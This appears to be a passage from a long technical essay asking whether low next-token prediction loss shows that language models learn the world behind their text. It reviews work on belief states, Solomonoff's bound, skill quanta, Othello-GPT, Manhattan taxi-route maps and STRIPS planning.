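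Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to represent a different belief state, and the predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied. Inserting random belief states didn't have this effect. But a belief state includes the probabilities for the next token, which might be enough to explain the change. The experiment didn't settle whether the models use the rest of the belief state for later predictions.

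Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable slightly altered its activations, and so its choice of words. The variable had eight possible values, arranged in a ring. At each token, it had a 95% chance of keeping its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone.

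A probe on the new model identified the hidden value 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal reader who knew exactly how the variable affected the text. The probe recovered the ideal reader's full set of probabilities less well, with an R² of 0.49. A control model was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, so there was no ring to learn. It still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. Most of the model's success therefore came from recognising the words that go with each value, though learning how the value moves seems to have added a little.

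Jerpelea also averaged the model's activations for each of the eight values and checked whether the averages formed a ring. He used only text from before the variable's first move, so that traces of the previous value couldn't create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted best, while it did not stand out in the control models. The model seems to have learned both the hidden variable's current value and something about how it changes, though the ring explained only 38% of the variation among the averages.

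### Solomonoff's bound

We assumed that our ideal reader already knew the rules of the source. A language model has to learn them from text, and a result due to Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of inductive inference in the 1960s, shows how well this could work in principle. Suppose a predictor considers many possible sources. It gives each source i a starting weight wᵢ and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. If the true source is μ, then the average M gives any text x a probability of at least

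$$M(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The inequality holds because M(x) is a sum of terms that can't be negative, and one of them comes from the true source. So however long the text is, the predictor's total loss is at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits more than that of someone who knew the true source from the start. If we treat the three starting points in the cycle as three possible sources with weights of 1/3 each, the bound is 1.585 bits, which equals the total excess in the table.

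Solomonoff's universal predictor takes a weighted average over every source that a computer program can describe. A source whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor's total excess loss on text from that source is at most about K bits. Averaged over the text, the excess approaches zero as the text gets longer. This holds without any advance knowledge of the source, as long as some program can describe it. AIXI, the idealised agent that Branwen mentions, uses the same weighted average.

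This isn't guaranteed for a trained network. As Shalizi and Crutchfield note, no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, because none can determine which programs will finish running. So no real machine can compute the universal predictor. A network of fixed size can represent only some of the possible sources, and training adjusts one set of parameters instead of averaging over all of them.

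*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) proves a bound that accounts for the predictor's limited size. Like Hoffmann's scaling law, the bound has one term for limited data and one for limited size. The data term is the amount of information the predictor must learn about the source, divided by the number of training examples. But the proof also assumes an ideal learner that weighs all its possible models perfectly.

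Solomonoff's bound can be weak even for the universal predictor when the source is complicated. If a program for the source of human writing needed a trillion bits because it had to include many facts, the bound would still allow an average excess loss of 0.1 bits per token after 10 trillion tokens. The bound also limits only the loss, so the predictor may indefinitely divide its weight among many programs that produce the same predictions.

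### Different worlds behind the same text

Suppose the coin-toss source instead tosses its coin before each cycle begins and seals it in an envelope. The source prints 0, prints 1, then opens the envelope and prints the result. The result now exists throughout the cycle, whereas in the original source it doesn't exist until the third step. Both sources produce any given text with the same probability, so a reader couldn't tell from any amount of text which one produced it.

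Shai and colleagues point out that, for any source, infinitely many arrangements of hidden states can generate the same text. They expect transformers to represent the simplest one. A model can reach the lowest possible loss without representing what is in the envelope, or even that the envelope exists, because neither affects its predictions. Even a perfect loss therefore shows only that a model distinguishes states of the world that lead to different text. For real language, there could still be many such states, since people write about so many things.

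### Lookup tables

A predictor for the coin-toss source can also reach the lowest possible loss without working anything out. Only six sequences of three symbols can occur, so it can look up what comes next in a table with six rows. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program predicts every tic-tac-toe board position by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

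*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that an ideal table that predicts from only the last ℓ symbols has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ, where I is the information that everything before a certain point provides about everything after it. When a symbol is unexpected because of something further back, it reveals information about that earlier text. Only I bits can be revealed, which limits the total excess loss from such surprises. If the source has n hidden states, I is at most log n, however far the source's patterns extend.

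A table can therefore come close to the floor without tracking anything beyond its window, but it may have to be enormous. With 1,000 hidden states, *I* can be as high as about 10 bits, and the table would need the last 100 symbols to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 bits. Even with only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of that length. Language may require even longer contexts. If its entropy follows the square-root formula that illustrated the weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture, *I* has no limit, and reducing the excess tenfold takes a context about a hundred times as long.

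This is why the loss has to be measured on new text and why the size of the model matters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. No training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, and no network could store them all. A model that predicts new text well must therefore treat unseen contexts like ones it has seen. The causal states are the ideal way to do this because they group exactly those contexts that have the same distribution over future text.

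A model could also reach a low loss with a large collection of partial rules that each work for some kinds of text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy's model, with the Earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets accurately, but it was convoluted and implied that the Moon was twice as far away at some times as at others. Researchers can check directly which kind of solution a network finds by training it on games and maps, where the true rules are known.

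Even if a compact solution exists, training may not be able to find it. Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some sources with n hidden states, no reasonably fast method can predict well on average without about as much data as a lookup table would need. The proof relies on a widely studied but unproven assumption that certain logic problems are hard. Only about n² numbers, plus n for each symbol, are needed to describe such a source, but finding them from the data could be impractical. We don't know whether human language is like these sources.

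### What a small gap allows

Real models aren't exactly at the entropy floor, and the average loss can hide large errors. A gap of 0.001 nats per token could mean a tiny error everywhere, or perfect predictions in 999 contexts out of 1,000 and an excess loss of 1 nat in the remaining one. In that one context, for example, the model might give a probability of only 0.37 to a word that the context makes certain. The point where Sutskever's detective novel names the culprit could be such a context.

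The gap limits how common such errors can be. Because no context has a negative excess, a gap of 0.001 nats means at most one context in 1,000 has an excess of 1 nat or more, and at most one in 100 has an excess of 0.1 nats or more. At Chinchilla's estimated gap of 0.16 nats, up to 16% of contexts could have an excess of 1 nat or more. These limits apply only to text from the same source, so even a perfect average loss guarantees nothing about the model's answer to a prompt unlike anything in that text.

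*The Belief State Transformer* includes an experiment in which a serious mistake would raise the loss only slightly. A model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several arms meeting at the centre, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because after that the model can follow the one connection that leads onward. Ordinary transformers learned to write valid paths but chose the arm at random. With two arms and a path of 20 points, this mistake would add 1 bit to the total loss, or 0.05 bits per point, but half the paths would end in the wrong place.

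Like Collobert and colleagues, Sharan and colleagues think average loss gives common wording too much weight. They conclude it may be the wrong measure for a system that needs to understand long-range connections. They suggest testing predictions only at chosen points, as questions about a text do, or giving more weight to less common words.

A small gap also limits how easily anyone could distinguish the model's writing from real text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers a test that examines some real text and the k tokens that follow it, and decides whether a model wrote those tokens. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it accuses the model when the model did write them and how often it does so when the model didn't. If the average gap is g nats per token, then

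$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,g}{2}}$$

With a gap of 0.001 nats, no test that uses 20 tokens can have an advantage above 0.1. With Chinchilla's estimated gap, the bound is already above 1 for 13 tokens, so it rules out nothing, because an advantage can't be greater than 1.

Whether a model's loss is exactly at the floor or only near it makes a sharp difference to what can be inferred about its internal form. A language model produces its probabilities by comparing its final internal vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, one model's final vectors are a linear transformation of the other's. The proof requires each model's vectors to vary in every available dimension, and it covers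 only the final vectors, which may not contain a belief state, as the coin-toss example shows.

Nielsen and colleagues then prove that even this similarity can disappear when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct two models that agree on the most likely token in every context but arrange their internal vectors differently. Making the token vectors longer makes both models more certain, which shrinks the KL divergence between them towards zero but leaves their internal arrangements as different as before. The researchers also trained image classifiers, which had quite different internal representations despite similar accuracy. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that size may encourage a common solution even though the loss doesn't require one.

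Developers can also train a model directly to form a belief state. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict both the next token and its own next internal vector, given the current vector and the next token. If it does both perfectly, the current vector must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the text, because you could use it to predict a token, use that token to find the next vector, and repeat until the end.

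## How much does knowledge of the world lower the loss?

Because the loss is an average over tokens, it can change very little when a model makes rare mistakes or learns something new. Suppose a model learns to track which characters in a story know a secret. At the tokens where this matters, it now gives the right word a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.1, which lowers the loss there by 3 bits. If this happens at one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by 0.0003 bits per token. For a model with a loss of 2 nats (2.89 bits) per token, that is an improvement of about 0.01%.

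An average gain of 0.0003 bits per token might be hard to distinguish from noise. The losses of two separately trained models might differ at random by about half a bit at a typical token. You would need about 11 million tokens of test text to be reasonably sure of the gain, and you still wouldn't know what had caused it. Training is noisy too, and if a model learns from 500,000 tokens at a time, the new skill helps with only about 50 of them.

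A skill that helps at one token in 10,000 would still help about 140 million times in the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. A skill that helped at one token in 10 billion would help only 140 times, and a model might well never learn it. For the more common skill, noise interferes more with measuring the gain than with learning the skill. Even the measurement is easy if you test only on passages where the skill matters, because the difference there is 3 bits.

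Branwen, by contrast, thinks these small late gains are the most valuable, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he compares them to improvements in human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and most of what people do is this routine. People differ in how they handle rare, unfamiliar choices, and one bad decision among millions can send someone to jail. A slight improvement in the average decision could therefore matter a great deal if it came from those rare choices.

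The analogy shows how a small gain can be valuable, but not why the last gains should be. Learning the exact wording of an obscure software licence could also lower the loss by 0.0003 bits per token. Some knowledge of people, such as the sentiment of a review, lowers the loss early because it affects many words. Branwen's claim holds only if much of what remains to be learned after the common patterns is knowledge of people and the world rather than trivia.

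Percentages of the total loss also make late progress look smaller than it is. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that most of the loss is entropy, so all the loss from a model's misunderstandings is in the small remainder. By Hoffmann's formula, increasing the training text from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a very large model by only about 8%, but nearly halves the part that comes from limited text.

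### Images near the floor

Henighan's experiment with photographs is the most direct test of whether late gains matter. The researchers first trained models to predict web images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, one colour value at a time. Each image has 3,072 of these values. For a model with N parameters, the fitted loss in nats per value was

$$L(N) = 2.20 + \left(\frac{N}{63}\right)^{-0.13}$$

which gives these approximate losses:

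| Parameters | Loss per colour value | Excess over the fitted floor | Excess per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.48 nats | 0.28 nats | 870 nats |
| 10 million | 2.41 nats | 0.21 nats | 650 nats |
| 100 million | 2.36 nats | 0.16 nats | 480 nats |
| 400 million | 2.33 nats | 0.13 nats | 400 nats |

The loss falls by only about 3% between 10 million and 400 million parameters. To turn these models into classifiers, Henighan and colleagues removed the output layer, averaged the final activations over the whole image and fed the result to a new layer. They then trained the entire network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classification error rate kept falling as a power of model size well beyond 10 million parameters, with no clear sign of levelling off. Compared with training on the labels alone, predicting images first helped large models greatly but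 made almost no difference to small ones.

Knowing what a photograph shows lowers a predictor's loss very little. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so telling an ideal predictor the category would lower its loss by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the lowest possible loss for a whole image is nearly 10,000 bits. A model could therefore get much better at recognising objects with hardly any visible change in its loss.

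However, by Henighan and colleagues' own fit, the 400-million-parameter model is still about 400 nats, or 580 bits, above the floor on each image, which is far more than the "last few bits" they credit with much of the meaning. The loss curve looks flat mainly because the floor is so high, and the model still has plenty to learn besides what the image shows. The researchers also suggest that pretraining may improve classification by keeping a network from fitting its labelled examples too closely, as large networks trained only on the labels did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the improvement comes from particular bits.

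### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns knowledge and skills in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a basic skill, such as adding numbers. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or hasn't, and that it learns the quanta that most reduce the loss first. They also assume that the frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law, so that the quantum ranked k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), for some positive α.

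In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum, and every quantum saves the same number of bits when it applies. A network that has learned the first n is then missing the savings from all the rest, so its excess loss is

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the excess falls as a power of size. This explains how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. It also means that the last bits of improvement come from the quanta a model needs least often, which aren't necessarily deeper than the common ones.

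The model works on an artificial task with the right structure. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 problems, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some problems came up much more often than others, following a power law. The networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. Their loss on each problem dropped abruptly, but their average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

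For real text, the researchers measured the loss of several Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens added little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. A high loss may reflect missing knowledge, or it may just mean that the writer could have chosen many different words. Arora and Goyal note that you can't separate entropy from excess loss at a given token without asking people what they would expect.

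The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, as the quantum model predicts, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The quantum model can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

Henighan and colleagues asked models from the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest model gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones identified the answer as a president but favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest answered both correctly. Each partial improvement lowered the loss, even when the model still favoured the wrong name for the second president.

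Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar results, on the theory that the model used the same parts to predict them. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. In most groups, it was predicting the same token each time for the same reason. These are modest skills, as you would expect from a model with 19 million parameters, and we can learn little from them about what the last bits contain.

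The sizes of the groups fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The researchers had expected −1.08, because the Pythia models' loss fell with size to the power −0.083. But that exponent appears to describe the whole loss, including the floor, whereas their theory concerns only the loss above it. Hoffmann's formula subtracts a floor, and its exponent for model size is 0.34, which would imply −1.34. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured value is compatible with both predictions.

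The difference in exponents affects how much the rare skills lower the loss in total. With an exponent of 0.34, each tenfold increase in the number of quanta learned removes 54% of the remaining excess loss. With an exponent of 0.083, it removes only 17%, so a model would have to learn over 4,000 times as many quanta to halve the excess.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantum model with a "Domino" model, in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n. In the quantum model, rarer skills take longer to learn, so the loss should fall more slowly with training time than with model size. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for training time and model size, which seems closer to published results. Neither model can be the full explanation, because both would predict an exponent of zero for model size if the usefulness of the k-th skill were proportional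 to 1/k, as the frequency of the k-th most common word roughly is.

### From fewer mistakes to more skills

Arora and Goyal reason from the loss to skills, without assuming that a model learns skills one at a time. They use a sentence by Terry Winograd in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Grammatically, "they" could be either group, but anyone familiar with councils and demonstrations knows it means the councilmen. If you ask a model who feared violence and it gives each answer a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit. A person's loss would be zero, so the entire bit is excess loss.

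Ordinary text rarely contains such questions, and a model can predict the sentence itself well without knowing who "they" are. Not knowing raises its loss only if the following text depends on the answer. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that, for suitable questions about each passage, a model's average loss on the answers closely tracks its excess loss on the text. They prove something like this only for artificial questions, such as whether the next word is in list A or list B. Much of the connection they draw between loss and understanding is therefore an assumption.

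They also assume that understanding a passage requires k skills, drawn at random from a large set. Understanding Winograd's sentence requires knowledge of pronouns, cause and effect, and what councils do, and another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need a different mixture. Finally, they assume that the excess loss falls with scale, as the scaling laws describe.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a share θ of passages. Those mistakes might all fall on passages that need the same few skills, leaving the model hopeless at them. The proof shows that this can't happen to many skills at once. Even if you choose the worst possible set of passages, there aren't enough that rely on the same small group, because each passage also needs several other random skills. For a large collection of text, all but a share a of the skills have an error rate of at most bθ, provided that

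$$k\,\theta\, D(ab\,\|\,a) \;>\; H(\theta)$$

H(θ), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability θ, measures how many ways there are to choose the bad passages. D(ab‖a), the KL divergence between yes-or-no events with probabilities ab and a, measures how unlikely it is that so many of the skills in those passages come from the same small group. If each passage needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. If the model makes mistakes on 5% of passages, this limit falls to about 16%.

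The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Halving the excess loss makes the guarantee for pairs of skills as good as it was for single skills. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that has learned most of 10,000 skills from 10 billion tokens. By their approximate rule, each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, so with 10 trillion tokens the model would be just as good at most combinations of eight skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such combinations, far too many to have all appeared in training, so a model that does well on new text that requires them can't just have memorised them.

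This answers the worry that a low loss might come entirely from stored examples. But when some skills are more common than others, the theorem weights them by frequency, so the 20% of skills it leaves out could include every rare one. Tracking who knows a secret, needed at one token in 10,000, might be among them. The theory is therefore strongest for common skills and doesn't guarantee that a model has the rare ones Branwen values most.

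### How far back a model can read

Cagnetta and colleagues use two measurements of the text itself, rather than skills, to derive how quickly the loss falls with more training text. The first is how the entropy of the next token declines as the context grows to n tokens. They assume that the gap between this entropy and its limit shrinks like n^(−γ). The second is how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They assume that this correlation falls like n^(−β).

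A model can learn to use a token n places back only if its correlation with the next token stands out from chance. In a training text of P tokens, chance correlations are about P^(−1/2) in size. Setting n^(−β) equal to this gives the furthest distance the model can use, and putting that distance into the entropy curve gives the loss:

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad L(P)-H_\infty \;\propto\; \bigl(n^*(P)\bigr)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

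Here H∞ is the entropy rate. The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Increase in usable context from ten times more text | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
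| Reduction in excess loss from ten times more text | 35% | 28% |

The losses of models trained from scratch fell at close to the rates the formula predicted. The formula had not been adjusted to fit those rates, so this is a stronger test than fitting a curve to the results afterwards.

The theory predicts how fast a model learns, not what it learns, so the result leaves room for knowledge of the world to lower the loss. A model's loss can reach the entropy for a given length of context only if the model learns whatever an ideal predictor would know. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that once a model can use a stretch of context, it quickly learns to use it well, so that the main limit is how far back it can read. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences, so the formula doesn't apply to every model that learns correlations.

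The measured exponents matched the prediction. They should have differed from it if knowledge of the world were much slower to learn than other patterns and accounted for a large part of the loss. But the longest usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, which is enough for grammar and many facts but not for a plot. The researchers also estimated the entropies from the losses of trained models, so their estimates would miss any knowledge that all the models lacked. A fitted exponent is also far too imprecise to detect a skill that lowers the loss by only 0.0003 bits.

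### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If models learn skills in a fixed order, we should be able to tell from a model's loss how far along it is, whatever its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even though they differed in size and in how much text they had trained on. All the models used the same type of network, and their training text came from the same corpus and was split into tokens the same way.

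Henighan and colleagues had found something similar with models trained only on generated mathematical problems. Large and small models with the same training loss did almost equally well, even on problems harder than any in their training. Larger models did better on these problems only because they reached a lower loss. Arora and Goyal cite work by Xia and others in which perplexity also correlated with how well models learned tasks from a few examples, regardless of model size.

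Du and colleagues also found that, on certain tasks, ability appears only once the loss falls below a threshold. Other researchers had suggested that all-or-nothing scoring causes such jumps. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves only 8% of problems, while at 90% per step it solves 59%. Steady progress can therefore look sudden. But Du and colleagues also saw thresholds with gradual measures of performance. They conclude that you can't predict these abilities by extending the trend from models with higher losses.

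These comparisons hold only when the training text stays the same. A model trained mostly on computer code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same loss per character but very different abilities, because different skills would be common in their texts. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that even models with equal losses can differ somewhat on language tasks. A close match between loss and ability also doesn't show which part of the drop in loss produced the ability, because a model's spelling, memory for phrases and knowledge of the world tend to improve together during training.

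## In games, maps and orbits, do predictors learn the underlying system?

Board games and street maps can be described completely, so researchers can train a network only on sequences of moves or turns, then compare what it has learned with the true rules and state. They can't make the same comparison for a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody has a complete description of the world behind that text.

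### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't record these colour changes, so to work out who owns a square, you have to track every capture there since a disc was first placed on it.

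In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the starting four, and the input did not specify that the squares formed a board. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

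When Othello moves are chosen at random, a predictor benefits from knowing which moves are legal, but not from knowing strategy. If ten moves are legal and equally likely, the lowest possible loss is 3.3 bits, compared with 5.9 bits for a model that treats all 60 squares as equally likely. Othello is a favourable case for the argument that prediction can lead models to learn the underlying system, because knowing the board position lowers the loss at nearly every token. In a novel, knowing who holds a secret might help at one token in 10,000.

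On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised sequences, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the error rates at the best layer:

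| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Next, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers could otherwise recompute the old board from unedited activations. Measured against the edited board, the model's top moves in 1,000 ordinary positions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible positions are the stronger evidence, since the model can't have remembered which moves followed them in training.

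*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe worked much better, with less than 10% errors, if it labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network's code for the board was simpler than the earlier linear probe's poor result had suggested. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a predictor needs to represent only which discs belong to whoever moves next. The black-and-white probe did poorly because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and no weighted sum can make that switch.

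Experiments with chess have given similar results. Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves, and the models learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Karvonen (2024) later found representations of the game inside a chess-playing language model.

### What a probe can show

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda warns that a powerful probe could itself calculate the board from the list of moves. Two results make this unlikely for Othello-GPT. The same probes had an error rate of about 25% on an untrained network, whose activations also contain information about the moves. A linear probe, which is far too simple to track captures, succeeded once it had the right labels.

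Because the edits changed Othello-GPT's predictions, the network must also use its representation of the board. But a network could represent the board well and still make some predictions with shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a representation causally complete only if it fully determines the output, and they don't expect to find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT. Othello-GPT's representation seems incomplete too. They report that closer studies found the network also relies on brittle heuristics, which work in many positions and fail in others.

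### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a more complicated world, the streets of Manhattan. They generated three kinds of routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides: shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise, and random walks. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", without naming the intersections along the way. The map has about 4,600 intersections and 9,800 one-way connections, and the random-walk data contains 91 million routes.

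The networks, which had the same design as GPT-2, learned to predict legal turns almost perfectly, with the best one right 99% of the time. But this is a weak test of whether a network has learned the map, because even a random guess is sometimes legal. Small errors also add up, since a model that gets 1% of turns wrong will make at least one illegal turn on more than a quarter of 32-turn routes.

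The researchers therefore tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes of the same length and are heading for the same destination, they have the same possible continuations. The test samples continuations from the model after one route and checks whether the model also assigns each of them more than some small probability after the other. The compression score is the share that pass, which is 1 for the true map.

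A model that accepted every continuation would also score 1, so a companion test compares two routes that lead to different corners or have different destinations. If the map allows a continuation after only one of the routes, the model should accept it only after that route. Together, the tests check whether a model groups histories by everything that could follow, as Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states do, and not just by the next token.

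The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and roads that passed over others. The models also became much less reliable when a taxi was forced off its route. The researchers concluded that the models, despite predicting the next turn well, had not recovered the street map.

### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and came to a different conclusion about the model trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations there and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a direction in activation space, and with these directions they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes.

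To test whether the model uses this information, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's true position and added the direction for another corner. Both corners were one turn from the destination. In 200 sampled cases, the model then chose the correct turn from the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections.

The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. A separate linear probe found the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns from intersections it hadn't trained on.

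Routes can go wrong even with a map this good because the model has to represent about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, which makes their directions overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, another intersection can have the strongest signal, and the model then favours turns that are legal there. This happens mainly in unfamiliar conditions, such as the tests, where the start and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. Even so, only 8.5% of the test rides contained an illegal turn. Each illegal turn appears on the drawn map as a false street, so mistakes scattered over many rides can make that map look badly wrong.

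The compression score also depends on more than whether a model represents its current location. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the activations still indicated the correct intersection 99.8% of the time. The model often went wrong after that intersection, in the rest of the route.

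As a further check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation that the model loses track of the taxi's position. But that can't be the whole problem, because the compression score was well short of 1 even when the researchers supplied the position throughout.

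They also found that the model's knowledge of the map depends heavily on its training routes:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Correct next intersection found by a probe | Test rides without an illegal turn | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 0.52 |

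The networks in the last two rows are the same size, so their training data must account for most of the difference. A taxi on a shortest path nearly always heads towards its destination, so many of its turns can be predicted from the general direction. Beckmann and colleagues found that the shortest-path models had a working "goal compass" that tracked this direction, despite their weak maps. On a random walk, direction helps much less, and information about which turns are legal at each corner helps more. This fits the general argument that a model learns the knowledge that lowers its loss on its training text, but it also shows that this knowledge can be very different for two bodies of text from the same world.

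Some of the weakness may come from too little training. Teoh and colleagues trained a network on the random walks for six passes through the data, because its performance had not leveled off after one pass, the amount used in the original study. After six, 97% of its routes between unfamiliar pairs of points were valid. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained on shortest paths for 30 passes. A linear probe then identified the current intersection 93% of the time, far better than the first row of the table would suggest. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one in the table, because high accuracy at busy intersections can raise an average even if accuracy at the many quiet ones is low. The longer-trained model still had a compression score of only 0.11.

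None of these studies measured how far the models' losses were above the entropy floor, and a model whose top choice of next turn is almost always right can still have a loss well above it. The Manhattan results therefore show that a model can make accurate top predictions with a poor map, but not that it can reach a near-minimal loss with one.

### Correct rules, unreliable use

Networks trained on planning problems show a similar gap between what researchers can extract from a model and what the model does. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) used five simple worlds, such as one where blocks are stacked and one where cars are ferried between ports. STRIPS is a standard way to describe such worlds, in which each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which it makes true or false. For example,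 to put block A on block B, you must be holding A and nothing may be on B. Afterwards, your hand is empty and A is on B.

The networks read sequences of actions and learned to judge whether each action was possible. This differs from ordinary next-token training because the data included impossible actions, labelled as such. The data also included information about the first and last states of each sequence.

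In the larger block-stacking world, an ordinary transformer classified 99.4% of its training sequences correctly but only 24% of test sequences up to four times as long. A sequence counted as correct only if the network judged every action in it correctly, so a network with a 1% error rate per action would pass only about 37% of sequences with 100 actions. A different attention mechanism, which favours the most recent relevant action, raised the score on long sequences to 99.8%.

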